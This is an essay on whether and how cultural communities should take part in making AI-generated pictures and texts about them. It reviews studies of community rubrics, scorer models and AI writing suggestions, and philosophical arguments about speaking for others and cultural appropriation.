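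Janke wrote on 1 September 2026 that no Australian law yet lets Indigenous people assert these rights, although the government promised one in its 2023 cultural policy. She wants genuine Indigenous decision-making in the government's planned Office of AI. The alliance that promotes the CARE principles devoted its 2026 meeting in Mexico City to AI, and members called for more Indigenous participation and Indigenous-led uses. In the United States, tribes may make their own copyright laws, according to Native News Online, and the scholar Trevor Reed argues that each tribe should decide whether the federal copyright act applies on its land. But tribal courts have limited power over outsiders, so a tribal copyright law would do little against a company in another state.

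At present, a contract is the most dependable way for a community to get a binding say over the content. A council that owns good photographs or employs the only fluent translators can withhold them until the publisher agrees to a review, a veto and a share of the income. This works only if the publisher needs what the community has, so it doesn't help when the publisher finds a generated picture good enough.

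### Members, experts and official bodies

When a publisher wants to involve the community, whom to ask depends on the decision at hand. Any member can say how a portrayal comes across to someone it depicts, and may notice what outsiders miss, as did the Bangladeshi man who had never seen a Brahmin wear that kind of turban. A cultural expert, from inside or outside the community, can check facts and explain their history. An official body, such as an elected council or a group of elders whose authority the community accepts, can give consent.

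Community members, experts and representatives can't easily stand in for one another. Kevin Lewis is both a member and an expert, but his skill in Cree doesn't entitle him to license the language on behalf of his nation. A council may have the right to approve a picture without knowing that the beadwork in it is wrong. The people in Maringá seem to have understood the limits of their own position. Potiguara notes that they wrote their manifesto as individuals, with different responsibilities and degrees of authority in their communities. Their demand that peoples choose their own representatives would rule out what Arnstein called placation, in which officials pick a few agreeable people who aren't accountable to their communities.

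Who can give permission also depends on what the picture shows. Aboriginal body markings belong to particular language groups, so permission has to come from the group concerned. The wildlife presenter's paint belongs to no group, so no council could approve it. Mason would have to remove the paint, or choose a particular people and ask them. Opinions need a different approach, because an official body can't consent on behalf of the people who hold them. For example, Terri Janke and Company, Janke's law firm, mentions a lobby group that allegedly used AI to create Indigenous characters voting no in Australia's referendum on an Indigenous Voice to Parliament. A group that wants to show Indigenous no voters could film real ones.

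Showing a picture to community members for checking can itself break the community's rules about who may see it. When Brazil's TV Globo broadcast a Bororo funeral, it included parts of the ritual that Bororo women are not supposed to know about. The Bororo film-maker Paulinho Ecerae Kadojeba cut those parts from his own 2009 film of the ritual. A producer who sent generated pictures of the funeral to a Bororo woman for review could make the same mistake as TV Globo before publishing anything.

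### When the community refuses

Consent means little unless community members can also refuse. If a publisher has only informed or consulted them, it can weigh their refusal and still go ahead. In a partnership, a refusal ends the joint project, and when members are in control, the project can't happen without them. The publisher should establish which of these applies before asking for consent, because members who believe they have a veto and then see the book in a shop are likely to refuse all later requests.

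People may also refuse only part of a project. The village in the schoolbook example might welcome pictures of the meal and the speeches but not of the masks. Among the Mende, the women's society, Sande, has its own masked dancers and keeps much of its knowledge from outsiders, so a district official would have no right to approve pictures of the masks. Others might accept drawings by a local artist but not a generated picture, or accept the picture but not the use of their photographs to train AI models. A publisher will probably get permission for more by asking about each of these separately than by asking for a single yes or no.

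Refusing to let data be used is the hardest form of participation to enforce. *IKTRACE* (2026) cites the Algonquian Dictionaries Project, which strictly prohibits unauthorised data mining and once demanded that AI repositories delete improperly extracted data. A project can demand deletion only if it notices the copying, and deletion doesn't remove copies that others have already downloaded.

Community members may also disagree. The Royal College of Art workshop let each participant decide whether to share their data, which is simple and respects individuals. Under the CARE principles, however, authority belongs to the community, and an embroiderer who releases her designs could be releasing patterns that her neighbours also regard as theirs. A publisher can reduce this risk by using only material that nobody objects to, although one person could then block what everyone else wants. Or it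 can follow the community's own procedure for settling such disputes, if one exists and outsiders can learn what it is.

Communities often don't reply when publishers ask them to take part. A village council with no paid staff may get several such requests and answer none of them. Residents in Arnstein's day were already complaining about constant surveys, and some communities demanded a fee for interviews. Free, prior and informed consent requires agreement, so a publisher can't treat silence as a yes. It can pay people for their time, give them more time, or choose another subject. If the village refuses, a label on its photographs could record that, so that the next publisher knows before it writes.

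## Does community participation make the portrayal better?

A publisher who pays villagers for their time and waits for a council's decision will want to know how this improves the book. Members can catch mistakes, as Kevin Lewis did when he saw sample pages of the Cree word book. They can also explain how they want strangers to see them, which nobody can look up. Researchers have measured how members judge generated pictures, and some have trained models on material that members chose. There is less evidence on whether members' involvement itself improves the portrayal.

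### A marking scheme for a guide cane

*Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, by Nari Johnson and colleagues, mostly at Microsoft Research, tested whether members' knowledge could become a rubric, or marking scheme, that a computer can apply. Between December 2024 and April 2025 the researchers held hour-long online workshops with ten blind and low-vision people in the UK, eight people from Kerala and nine from Tamil Nadu, two states in southern India. Each group discussed two objects:

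- For the blind and low-vision group, the objects were the guide cane, which its user holds diagonally across the body to detect obstacles, and the braille notetaker, an electronic device for writing and reading braille.
- For the Kerala group, they were the *kasavu* saree, which is off-white with a gold border, and the *chundan vallam*, or snake boat, a long racing boat.
- For the Tamil Nadu group, they were *pallanguzhi*, a board game played with shells or seeds, and the *mridangam*, a drum.

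Participants looked at a mix of generated pictures and real photographs, with descriptions for those who couldn't see them. They said whether each picture was good enough to represent the object to the public, explained why, and then listed what mattered most. The researchers condensed the answers into yes-or-no tests, and a picture had to pass all of them. The guide cane had seven tests, grouped under two headings.

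| What participants wanted | Tests |
|---|---|
| A blind person could use the object | The cane is not deformed. Its handle is not curved. It is a long stick, about five feet. Parts of its body are white. It has a tip at the bottom. |
| Nobody would confuse it with something sighted people use | It is not a wooden walking stick. It has no decorative stripes like a candy cane. |

For comparison, Johnson and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, write a rubric for each object. Its rubric for the saree overlapped heavily with the one from Kerala. Its rubric for the mridangam left out the black circular patch on the drumhead, which gives the drum its tone. Its rubric for the braille notetaker required a "display for visual feedback", which is no use to a blind person.

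An outsider could have corrected the last mistake by reading a manufacturer's website. But the blind participants also wanted pictures to show a notetaker with a braille keyboard, although models with an ordinary typewriter keyboard are common. They thought the braille keyboard conveyed their tactile culture better and supported their campaign for public spending on accessible technology. Either picture would be accurate, so fact-checking could not have revealed this preference.

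When a researcher applied the finished rubrics to the workshop pictures, the results matched the participants' majority judgement for over 80% of the pictures. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that this is a weak test, because those same judgements had gone into the rubrics. Participants disagreed with one another on a third of the pictures. The researchers dropped contested criteria, such as whether a cane may have red reflective tape. This keeps the rubric short but can favour the assumptions of a group's dominant members.

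The researchers then used GPT-4o to apply the members' rubrics to 300 new pictures from five image generators, and compared its verdicts with those of the researcher who had run the relevant workshops. The two agreed on 78% to 88% of the pictures, depending on the object. This agreement is less impressive than it seems because few of the pictures were any good. The last column of the table, which is not in the study, shows the agreement a program would reach by rejecting every picture.

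| Object | Pictures the researcher passed | AI judge's agreement with the researcher | Agreement from rejecting everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40% | 84% | 60% |
| Braille notetaker | 8% | 82% | 92% |
| Pallanguzhi | 18% | 78% | 82% |
| Mridangam | 10% | 84% | 90% |
| Kasavu saree | 12% | 88% | 88% |
| Snake boat | 0% | 83% | 100% |

The AI judge beat the program that rejects everything only for the guide cane. It recognised 87% of the good sarees but only 22% of the good pallanguzhi boards. It was reliable on colour, agreeing with the researcher 98% of the time on whether a cane was white, but it agreed only 39% of the time on whether the dots formed a valid braille character and 43% on the shape of the boat's stern. Community members had said that many of these details were essential. Newer models may do better, but someone from the community would have to check.

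### Learning one person's judgement

A rubric judges a picture part by part, which works for a cane but less well for a scene with people in it. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) instead trains a model to imitate a community member's overall rating. The researchers worked with an organisation of people with vision impairments in Kenya, one of people of short stature in Kenya, and one of little people in the United States. The study therefore concerns disability as much as nationality, though the method would apply to any group.

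The work had several steps.

1. A leader whom the organisation had designated consulted its members and put together a library of 400 real photographs, grouped by themes such as education and work, with descriptions of what mattered in each.
2. The researchers drew 100 descriptions from the library and gave each to three image generators, which produced 300 pictures.
3. The leader rated each picture from 1 to 5 for how well it represented the community.
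4. The researchers used these ratings to adapt a small Microsoft model, Phi-4-Multimodal, with the LoRA method that the Beyond Bias workshops used.
5. They tested the result on 90 to 120 new pictures per community, which the same leader also rated.

They measured success with Kendall's tau, which is the share of picture pairs that the model and the leader put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. A tau of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no agreement beyond chance. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.5 means the two agree on about 75% of pairs.

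The models trained on the leaders' ratings scored 0.22 for the Kenyan organisation of people with vision impairments, 0.35 for Kenyans of short stature and 0.50 for little people in the US. Without the ratings, the same model scored about zero for all three groups, so the ratings clearly helped. The best existing general-purpose measure scored lower than the trained models, at 0.15, 0.20 and 0.34, but the differences were too small to rule out chance after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

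The researchers also tried the models as filters. The untrained version let through at least 95% of the pictures, whether the leader had rated them well or badly. The trained ones let through 69% to 90% of the well-rated pictures and 20% to 50% of the badly rated ones. A website using such a filter would show a noticeably better selection. This is probably the most direct evidence that members' judgement can improve what an audience sees, although no member would have to look at the individual pictures.

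But the only judge in the test was the community leader whose ratings had trained the model, so the study measures how well a model learns one leader's taste. When the Kenyan leader for people with vision impairments rated some pictures a second time, the two sets of ratings had an agreement of only 0.54, on a scale where 1 means identical. This may be because it is hard to turn a feeling about a picture into a number.

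The researchers also removed images with deformed bodies before the leaders saw them. This was kind, but as a result the filter may not catch the worst images.

### One checklist for every culture

A single test for all cultures would take less work than a separate rubric or model for each community. In *Back to the Communities*, Kiden, Peter and colleagues (2025) tried to build one. They listed the features that researchers use as stand-ins for culture, such as food, clothing and festivals, and showed the list to 34 people from many countries in three online workshops. The participants added many more, including posture, tribal marks and ways of greeting, but several warned against using the list as a universal test. They wanted people who know the culture to judge each picture for its particular use, since a history book and a fantasy novel need different pictures. Some also said a picture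 could feel "off" for reasons they couldn't explain, and a checklist can't cover such faults.

The researchers replaced the checklist with a discussion. People from one culture write down what they expect to see, generate pictures from fixed prompts, rate them separately and then discuss them. Groups from eight countries, each made up of a researcher and two or three other people, rated 312 pictures in total. They found stereotypes in nearly 75% of the pictures and considered about half of those demeaning.

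A universal test would have hidden the differences between the groups. The Swiss found stereotypes in every picture but considered none of them demeaning, partly because Switzerland itself sells that idealised image to tourists. The Ugandans, whose pictures showed grass-thatched huts even when the prompt named the capital, called 60% of the pictures demeaning and worried that they would put tourists off. The test for a colonial gaze supports both groups' judgments, since a chalet doesn't suggest that the Swiss are backward.

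Members of the same group also disagreed with each other. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is complete agreement and 0 is no more than chance), averaged 0.53 for the Pakistani group, 0.01 for the South Korean group and −0.06 for the Nigerian group. In the Nigerian group, the two men liked a picture that the only woman, who was also the only member still living in Nigeria, found demeaning. Only the German-speaking Swiss participant objected to Bavarian lederhosen in a picture of Switzerland. The French-speaking Swiss had not noticed them.

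With three or four people in a group, these figures are weak evidence about nations, but they show that the verdict can depend on who is asked. The Pakistani and Irish groups, which agreed most, also had the most similar members, each being made up of women of similar ages. If a publisher recruits three friends and they all agree, that may only reflect how similar they are.

### Training a model on what residents choose

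Community members can also supply the pictures a model learns from. For *SCoFT*, Liu, Schaldenbrand and colleagues (2024) recruited at least five people for each of China, Korea, India, Mexico and Nigeria, all of whom had lived in that country for at least five years. Each person provided 20 to 30 captioned pictures, either their own photographs or ones they had found through Google. The researchers adapted Stable Diffusion using the resulting collection, called CCUB, which has 150 to 200 pictures per country.

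A model that trains on so few pictures tends to copy them, so the researchers also used its own stereotypes as examples of what to avoid. For each resident's picture, they had the unmodified model draw a scene with the same layout and a caption ending in, say, "in Korea". Training then pushed new pictures towards the resident's version and away from the model's old one. In simplified form, the quantity that training tries to reduce is

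loss = the larger of 0 and (distance to the resident's picture − *λ* × distance to the old picture + *m*)

Here *λ* sets how much the old picture counts and *m* is a safety margin. In an invented example, *λ* is 1 and *m* is 0.2. A new picture at a distance of 0.5 from the resident's and 0.4 from the old one has a loss of 0.5 − 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.3, so the model still has to change. If the distances become 0.3 and 0.6, the sum is negative, so the loss is 0 and the model needs no further change. The distances compare what is in the pictures, so a different shade of wall matters less than a different kind of building.

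Fifty-one people from the five countries ranked sets of four pictures from best to worst, one from the original model and three from adapted versions. On cultural representation, the original model had an average rank of 3.07 and the full method 1.84, where 1 is best and random ranking would average 2.5. For offensiveness, the figures were 3.07 and 1.78. The average ranks were nearly the same on all four questions, so participants may have been ranking the pictures by general impression. Still, the preference was clear and appeared in every country.

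The experiment doesn't show how much of this improvement came from the residents, because every adapted version used pictures they had chosen rather than pictures chosen by a careful outsider. Two hundred well-captioned photographs of modern Lagos would probably improve an old model's portrayal of Nigeria whoever picked them. Some of the residents' pictures came from the same search engine an outsider would have used. For those, the residents contributed only the selection, and nobody has measured how much better they were at selecting than an outsider.

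Pictures can also improve when community members take part only as judges. *Culture-TRIP* (2025) describes software that refines prompts containing culturally specific terms, and reports that the pictures then match those terms better. Sixty-six people, each with at least three years' experience of one of eight countries, ranked the results. A study showing that members prefer the new pictures does not show that members are needed to make them.

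### An insider at the keyboard

An experiment with Indian and American writers suggests that even when a community member writes the content, using a chatbot can pull it towards an outsider's version.

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans who had always lived in their own countries. Each wrote four short pieces in English: one each on a favourite food, celebrity and festival, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. Some wrote unaided. For the rest, GPT-4o suggested up to ten words to finish the sentence whenever the writer paused, and the writer could accept the suggestion by pressing the tab key.

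The model's first food suggestion was always pizza or sushi, and its first festival suggestion was always Christmas. Most writers ignored most suggestions, but about half the text in the Indians' assisted essays still came from the model, compared with 42% for the Americans. Indian and American essays were more alike when assisted than when unaided (average cosine similarity 0.54 against 0.48). A program that guessed a writer's country from the essay was right 90.6% of the time for unaided essays and 83.5% for assisted ones. For the emails alone, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%, where chance would be about 50%, so the change went beyond which dish or festival people named.

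The assisted group may have moved towards the chatbot's own style, since the Americans' essays also became more like one another. To find the direction of the shift, the researchers compared assisted essays from each country with unaided essays from the other. Suggestions moved Indian writing towards unaided American writing by 0.22 standard deviations, and American writing towards unaided Indian writing by 0.12. Both effects are small. The Indian shift is larger, as one would expect from a model that suggests pizza first, but the evidence for a one-way shift is weaker than the paper's title suggests.

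Its examples show what such a pull might look like. One Indian writer working without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi at Diwali, while another, using AI, wrote of "family gatherings and joyous celebrations". An account of biryani written without AI mentioned the Malabar style, nutmeg and date chutney, while one written with AI praised the dish's "rich flavors and spices". The Diwali essay written with AI kept the lamps and fireworks, so it did not describe a Western festival, but it reads like a greetings card. A text can take on an outsider's view in this way even when an insider approved every word.

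The essays show little sign that the AI's suggestions changed what people liked. Three of the 24 Indians who wrote without AI wrote about Christmas, as did five of the 36 who used it, which is nearly the same share. Sushi appeared in three of the AI-assisted essays and none of the others.

In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) later tested whether the effect depends on a Western model and a non-Western writer. They had 86 Japanese and 89 American employees write emails to a boss in their own languages. Each employee wrote one email unaided, then two more with a ready-made draft for each. One draft was blunt, and the other was full of apologies and polite hedges. The researchers counted such polite and indirect expressions per 100 words.

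Without AI, the Japanese emails contained more of them. Japanese writers used 3.7 fewer with the blunt draft than in their own email, but the polite draft hardly changed their style. Americans used 4.9 more with the polite draft and hardly changed with the blunt one. People kept over 85% of the draft on average, so most of the shift came from wording they left unchanged.

The effect therefore worked in both directions, and between two rich countries, so "AI colonialism", Agarwal and colleagues' term for their own result, is a poor name for the mechanism. The default could be colonial, if most of the world writes with tools that start from American habits. The experiment exaggerates the everyday effect, because Sakai and colleagues chose the drafts that contrasted most and analysed only people who had opened both. More than a third of the Americans had not opened both, and some of them said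 they wanted to use their own words.

If a chatbot's draft about a festival begins with masks, a Mende author has to notice and delete them, and a tired author may not. If the author writes the opening first, the tool has something to follow. In a preliminary check, Agarwal and colleagues found that GPT-4o switched to Indian suggestions once the text gave it an Indian context. If the tool's defaults already suit Mende readers, a draft can save time without changing the author's style, as the polite draft did for the Japanese. So it helps to have community members use the tool, and it helps more if they have also had a say in how it works.

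### Tokens, wages and data

The projects so far were well-meant and mostly well run, but participation can also fail outright, most often because it comes too late. A Kenyan woman in one of Kiden and colleagues' workshops said, "if we only consider them after, it means it is not meaningful engagement". A late review ranks no higher than consultation on Arnstein's ladder of participation.

*Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), by Mona Sloane and colleagues, calls the abuse of participatory exercises "participation-washing". It argues that adding participation can't repair a system whose purpose and scale somebody else has already fixed. Sloane and colleagues say developers should recognise participation as work when it is work, fit consultation to its setting, and make participation as justice genuine and long-term. They add that the industry wants extractive methods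 that scale everywhere, whereas good participation depends on the place. They also propose a shared database of failed projects for others to learn from.

A quick review is better than none, and it can be enough to check plain accuracy. Anyone who reads Plains Cree could have stopped Thomas Bear's book in an hour, provided the publisher took their email seriously. Long engagements also take people away from other commitments, which Johnson and colleagues give as one reason for keeping their workshops short. But a late review doesn't change the choice of subject, so it doesn't help when that is the problem. A publisher can avoid participation-washing by stating exactly what the review covered, for example that two Mende teachers checked the captions after the pictures were final.

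Pay is often a problem too. Johnson and colleagues paid each UK participant £75 and each Indian participant 500 rupees, then about £4.50. The Indian participants supplied the same kind of knowledge, and the gap in pay was larger than the difference in prices between the two countries. Researchers can also credit contributors, which costs almost nothing. *The Human Labour of Data Work* (2025), about a collection of information on dishes from around the world, acknowledges the people who contributed local expertise in an appendix.

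*Power to the People* (2022) notes that some definitions of participation are broad enough to include people whose social media posts end up in AI training data, but objects that taking part "requires knowing that one is participating". It also recalls that large American companies adopted participatory design for office technology in the 1970s and 1980s. Involving workers improved the products and cut costs, but the method did not need to benefit those workers. Participation could likewise improve AI-generated content without benefiting the people who took part.

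Participants in Kiden and colleagues' workshops had a similar fear, that a community would hand over its knowledge and lose control of it. This could happen with the community scorers. Once a leader's 300 ratings have trained a model, a company that has the model can filter pictures of that community indefinitely without speaking to the leader again. The researchers have released the ratings so that others can improve the method, which is good scientific practice, and the leaders gave written consent to take part. But a community in this position should also settle who may use the scorer and for how long.

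### Who gets into the room

The Georgetown philosopher Olúfẹ́mi O. Táíwò has the best-known account of how well-placed members of a group come to speak for the rest. The term "elite capture" comes from research on development aid, where it describes local notables taking control of money meant for everyone. In his book *Elite Capture* (2022) and an earlier essay, Táíwò applies it to the habit of deferring to whichever member of a marginalised group is present. People who reach a seminar, a newsroom or an advisory board usually got there through schooling, money, language and contacts that most of their group lack. Deferring to them may feel humble, but it doesn't improve the position of those who are absent.

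He accepts that people's positions shape what they know, but he objects to deference as a substitute for building something useful. One of his examples is Flint, Michigan, where lead contaminated the water. The residents needed clean water more than they needed outsiders to honour their point of view, and they made more progress by working with scientists who could test the water.

The studies of generated content largely fit his description. Of the 34 people in Kiden and colleagues' workshops, 29 called themselves experts, and all of them spoke English. Nearly half of the South Asian viewers in Qadri's 2023 study were academics, and the viewers disagreed about whose version of South Asia counted. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* goes furthest, using a single leader's ratings as the standard for a whole community. The researchers argue that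 the leader had the authority to set that standard, because the leader spoke for an organisation after long work to build agreement within it, rather than as a typical member. They say that averaging in strangers' ratings would have overridden the representative the community had chosen.

That defence is fair for an organisation with members, meetings and a way to replace its leader, but less persuasive for a people of millions, where the representatives a publisher finds are likely to be those with a website.

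Defenders of participation can reply to Táíwò in several ways. The alternative to an imperfect insider is usually an outsider with even more schooling and money, and a Mende professor in Freetown still knows more about a Mende festival than an editor in London does. A publisher can also dismiss any verdict it dislikes by objecting that the adviser isn't typical, a standard the publisher doesn't have to meet. And the professor doesn't have to represent all Mende to know some facts, such as what a mask is called.

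These replies work better for facts than for preferences. If the professor says Mende people would rather see the speeches, that is a claim about millions of others, who must either have authorized the professor to speak for them or be asked themselves. Researchers could check such claims with a small survey, showing the leader's 300 pictures to 50 randomly chosen members and comparing their ratings with the leader's. Close agreement would justify relying on the leader, while any large differences would show whose views the leader had missed.

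### The missing comparison

None of these experiments compares the same content made with and without community members. The rubric study tests marking schemes, the scorers learn to predict ratings, *SCoFT* has no pictures chosen by outsiders, and the writing experiments vary only the tools that insiders use. The evidence that participation improves the portrayal is therefore indirect, though a direct trial would be feasible.

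A study could use 20 short illustrated lessons about Mende life, each with a one-paragraph brief. The briefs would cover ordinary subjects such as markets and schools as well as festivals. Teams would produce five versions of every lesson, using the same image generator and chatbot.

| Version | How the team makes it | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Usual practice | Outsiders work alone with a small budget | The starting point |
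| Extra research | Outsiders get as much money and time as the partnership, and spend it on books, archives and a scholar who is not Mende | What care achieves without members |
| Late review | Outsiders finish a draft, Mende reviewers comment, and the outsiders decide what to change | What a token review adds |
| Partnership | Mende members and outsiders agree on the scenes, the material, the prompts and the final version | What an early say adds |
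| Members alone | Mende authors use the same tools without outsiders | Whether an insider at the keyboard is enough |

The key comparison is between partnership and extra research. Without it, as in *SCoFT*, any improvement might come from the additional money. Each version also needs several randomly assigned teams, because one gifted editor could otherwise make a whole method look good.

The judges should be Mende people who had no part in making the lessons and who come from a different district from the makers, so that they don't recognise a neighbour's work. The researchers would choose them by lot, because a chief or a university would probably recommend the people Táíwò has in mind. They would draw from different towns, age groups and levels of schooling, with equal numbers of women and men, and would not tell the judges how each lesson was made. Cultural experts would separately count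 factual errors, and some of them should be outsiders so that the trial can show whether members and scholars catch different mistakes.

The judges would see two versions of a lesson side by side and say which one they would rather a stranger saw. They would also mark anything false, insulting or odd, and could reject both versions. If partnership made no difference, about half would prefer the partnership version. Detecting a true preference of 60% takes roughly 200 independent comparisons, and more in practice because answers from the same judge resemble each other. The researchers should publish the spread of opinion along with the average, since a lesson that half the judges love and half find shameful could have the same average as one that everyone finds acceptable.

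Stereotyping should be measured separately, because people can grow fond of a stereotype of themselves. The researchers could count how many of the lessons about ordinary subjects contain masks or drums, and do the same for matching lessons about a Swiss canton. They could also test pupils in London before the lesson and a month later on questions with correct answers, such as how many Mende people live in towns. The experiments on beards and headcovers measured beliefs within minutes, so a delayed test would add new evidence.

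Finally, the trial should record how many hours participants worked, how much they were paid, how many of their suggestions were kept, and what they thought of the process, including whether they would do it again. Without these measures, a partnership that produced the best lessons but left its members feeling used would count as a success.

The result for the Mende might not hold elsewhere. Johnson and colleagues' rubrics suggest that community members add the most where models know the least, as with the braille notetaker, and less for something like the saree. The trial would be worth repeating with a people whose festivals are widely covered online. In that case, the extra research might produce as few errors as the partnership, and any remaining difference would come from what members prefer strangers to see.

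## Is it wrong to represent a culture without its members?

Such a trial might show that well-funded outsiders can make lessons about Mende life that Mende judges like as much as any others. Many people would still say that the outsiders should have asked first. One way to test that view is to imagine a book whose only possible fault is that its makers didn't ask.

Suppose a London publisher produces an illustrated reader about Mende life for ten-year-olds in British schools. A chatbot drafts the text and an image generator makes the pictures. An editor spends months checking both against ethnographies, surveys and news photographs, and removes whatever is inaccurate. The book shows a market, a classroom, a wedding, a man who repairs phones and, on one page, a masked dance. It has no factual errors and doesn't make the Mende look like people of the past. The publisher never spoke to a Mende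 person about it, although thousands of Sierra Leoneans live in London.

No real publisher could be sure that its book about a culture contains no mistakes. Assuming there are none is still useful, because an objection that depends on mistakes calls only for better checking, and an editor can often check without asking members of that culture.

### Speaking about, for and as

The reader could contain any of these sentences:

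- "Many Mende families grow rice." Here the publisher speaks about the Mende and needs evidence.
- "The Mende want children everywhere to learn about their masks." Here it speaks for them, and needs their authority or at least a good reason to think they would agree.
- "I'm Jeneba, and my grandmother taught me to cook cassava leaves." Here it speaks as a Mende girl who doesn't exist. Novelists do this openly because readers know what a novel is, but a ten-year-old may well take Jeneba for a real child.

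In *The Problem of Speaking for Others*, the philosopher Linda Martín Alcoff (1991) asked whether it is ever valid to speak for people less privileged than oneself. One of Alcoff's opening examples is Panama in 1989. After Manuel Noriega overturned the country's elections, President George H. W. Bush announced that the Panamanian people had spoken and wanted Noriega out, and then planned an invasion. Bush was probably right about how most Panamanians had voted, but he spoke for them to justify a decision they had no part in. Getting a people's opinion right is therefore not enough to make someone their spokesman.

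Another of her cases is Anne Cameron, a white Canadian author who wrote about Native women in the first person. At a feminist book fair in Montreal in 1988, a group of Native Canadian writers asked Cameron to "move over" because her books disempowered Native authors, and she agreed.

The publisher can easily cut Jeneba and the sentence about what the Mende want. But a description can still end up speaking for a group, because that depends partly on the audience. The philosopher Wendy Salkin studies people who represent a group without being elected or appointed. Stanford Humanities and Sciences' *Philosopher Wendy Salkin tackles the ethics of speaking for others* includes one of her examples, the only Black person in a room, whom everyone else treats as speaking for all Black people. Townsend and Lupin discuss people whom others still treat as spokespersons even though they keep denying the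 role and the group never accepted them. If the reader is the only book about the Mende in a school library, pupils will probably take it as the Mende account of themselves, despite any disclaimer in the foreword.

### What remains of the objections when the book is accurate

Members of a culture know things about their own lives that outsiders can't look up, such as which picture of a funeral would shame a family, or which word from a 1950s ethnography people now find rude. The philosopher Uma Narayan calls the special insight of people who live under injustice "the epistemic privilege of the oppressed", a phrase quoted in *Cultural Appropriation Without Cultural Essentialism?* (Matthes, 2016). If a publisher shouldn't teach children what it can't check, it has to ask members about such things.

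The argument from knowledge loses most of its force when the book is accurate. It keeps some, because a publisher that guessed right about the funeral was still careless, like a driver who runs a red light and hits nobody. But the editor didn't guess about the price of rice or the number of children in school, and a survey is a better guide to those subjects than any single member of the culture. So the argument supports asking members only about subjects the written sources don't cover.

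The argument from authority holds that a people has authority over its heritage, that the dance and the wedding are Mende heritage, and that the publisher therefore needed Mende permission to show them, even if it showed them accurately. The UN declaration on Indigenous peoples' rights gives the general idea some official support. The conclusion doesn't quite follow, though, because authority over a wedding need not include authority over every description of it. The Portuguese have as good a claim to their weddings as the Mende have to theirs, yet nobody thinks a British schoolbook needs permission to describe a Portuguese one. A rule requiring permission for every true description would also let any people forbid outsiders to write its history.

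Nguyen and Strohl, in *Cultural Appropriation and the Intimacy of Groups* (2019), offer a narrower basis for such authority. A couple with a funny dance that they do when one of them is sad can ask their friends not to copy it, without having to prove that copying would harm them. They would have no such say over the Electric Slide, which everybody does. Nguyen and Strohl argue that something similar holds for large groups. A practice is intimate if it gives the people who take part a sense of common identity, and members may ask outsiders to leave it alone without giving a reason. Such a request gives outsiders a reason to comply, and a stronger one if the group is oppressed, but other considerations can override it.

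Nguyen and Strohl write about outsiders who borrow styles of dress or music. They set aside depicting a group as a separate matter, though they think their account would be a promising place to start. Applied to the reader, it would leave the publisher free to show the market and the phone repairs, which are no more intimate than the Electric Slide. It would not so easily permit showing the masked dance, particularly if the dancer belongs to Sande, the secretive women's society. Accuracy is no excuse here, since an exact copy of a love letter is a worse breach of intimacy than a garbled one. On this account the editor could not have settled the question by reading more books, because the answer depends on what the members want and somebody has to find that out.

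Anthropologists faced this problem long before image generators existed. In "Representing the Colonized", a 1989 essay in *Reflections on Exile and Other Essays*, Said discusses the Saramaka of Suriname. They guard their knowledge of "First-Time", the eighteenth-century events that give them their identity as a people, and keep it dispersed among their different groups. The anthropologist Richard Price recorded this knowledge with care, asked in his book *First-Time* (1983) whether publishing a secret would destroy its meaning, and then published it. Better research would only have made the problem worse, because it would have revealed more of the secret. Said thought the book extraordinarily valuable but noted that Price had passed over the moral question very briefly.

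Dodd (2021), in *Style Appropriation, Intimacy, and Expressiveness*, accepts that a group's intimacy can give outsiders reasons to hold back, but argues that the group can be wrong about whether someone has breached it. Carnegy-Arbuthnott rejects the intimacy account and argues that oppressed groups can have claims of ownership, though disagreement within the group heavily limits when such claims succeed. On either view, the publisher would owe an answer to a Mende reader who objected, but the objection would not automatically succeed.

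Matthes's own argument is about who gets believed, and it uses two terms from the philosopher Miranda Fricker. A person suffers a "credibility deficit" when prejudice makes others believe them less than they should, and has a "credibility excess" when others believe them more than they should.

1. A British publisher already gets more credence in British schools than a Mende author would, partly because of the history of British rule in Sierra Leone.
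2. When the publisher explains Mende life and no Mende person has a part in the book, teachers and pupils learn that the experts on the Mende are in London.
3. The next Mende author therefore finds it harder to get a hearing.
4. It is wrong to deepen a disadvantage that past injustice created, at least when one could easily avoid doing so.

All of these steps can happen even if the book contains no mistakes. Matthes quotes the film-maker Loretta Todd, who says that appropriation also happens when someone else "becomes the expert on your experience".

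The claim about the next Mende author is the doubtful one. James O. Young's 2008 book *Cultural Appropriation and the Arts* largely defends borrowing and depiction, and Matthes quotes Young as "deeply skeptical" that artists do much harm to the cultures they borrow from. Young accepted that Hollywood Westerns had harmed Native Americans, but thought it difficult to say how much. He also thought a harmful misrepresentation would be just as wrong if a member of the culture had made it. Matthes replies that the source matters too, because even a true account by an outsider can lower members' credibility. But Matthes only describes this mechanism and does not measure it. The effect on a single reader could go either way, since a child who enjoys the book may be more willing to read a Mende novelist later.

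The argument is much more convincing when applied to many books than to one. The Ojibwe writer Lenore Keeshig-Tobias described such a case in her 1990 newspaper article "Stop Stealing Native Stories". According to Broadview Press, many Indigenous writers in Canada could not get into the publishing industry at the time. Matthes also cites the philosopher Thomas Hurka, who observed that white authors wouldn't be keeping Native artists from an audience if those artists already had one. So how much wrong the publisher does depends partly on how many Mende authors other publishers print.

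The publisher could reduce this harm without asking anyone's permission. It could name the Sierra Leonean scholars whose work the editor relied on, quote them in the text and end the book with a list of books by Mende authors. Said complained that Western specialists on Africa used African writers as source material for their own research and did not answer those writers' challenges to it. An editor who takes facts about weddings from a Mende historian and then leaves her out of the book treats her the same way.

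A picture can be accurate and still insult the people it shows. Nguyen and Strohl take an example from Young, George Southwell's mural *Justice* in the Parliament Buildings in Victoria, British Columbia, which shows an Indigenous person on trial before a colonial judge. Colonial judges did try Indigenous people, so the scene is not false. The insult comes from the title and from the mural's location in the seat of the government that took over from those judges. Young thought that when members of a culture widely find a work profoundly offensive, this is some reason to think it wrong, and a decisive reason if nothing weighty counts in the work's favour. The publisher might have foreseen such an offence, but the quickest way to find out is to show the pages to a member of the culture.

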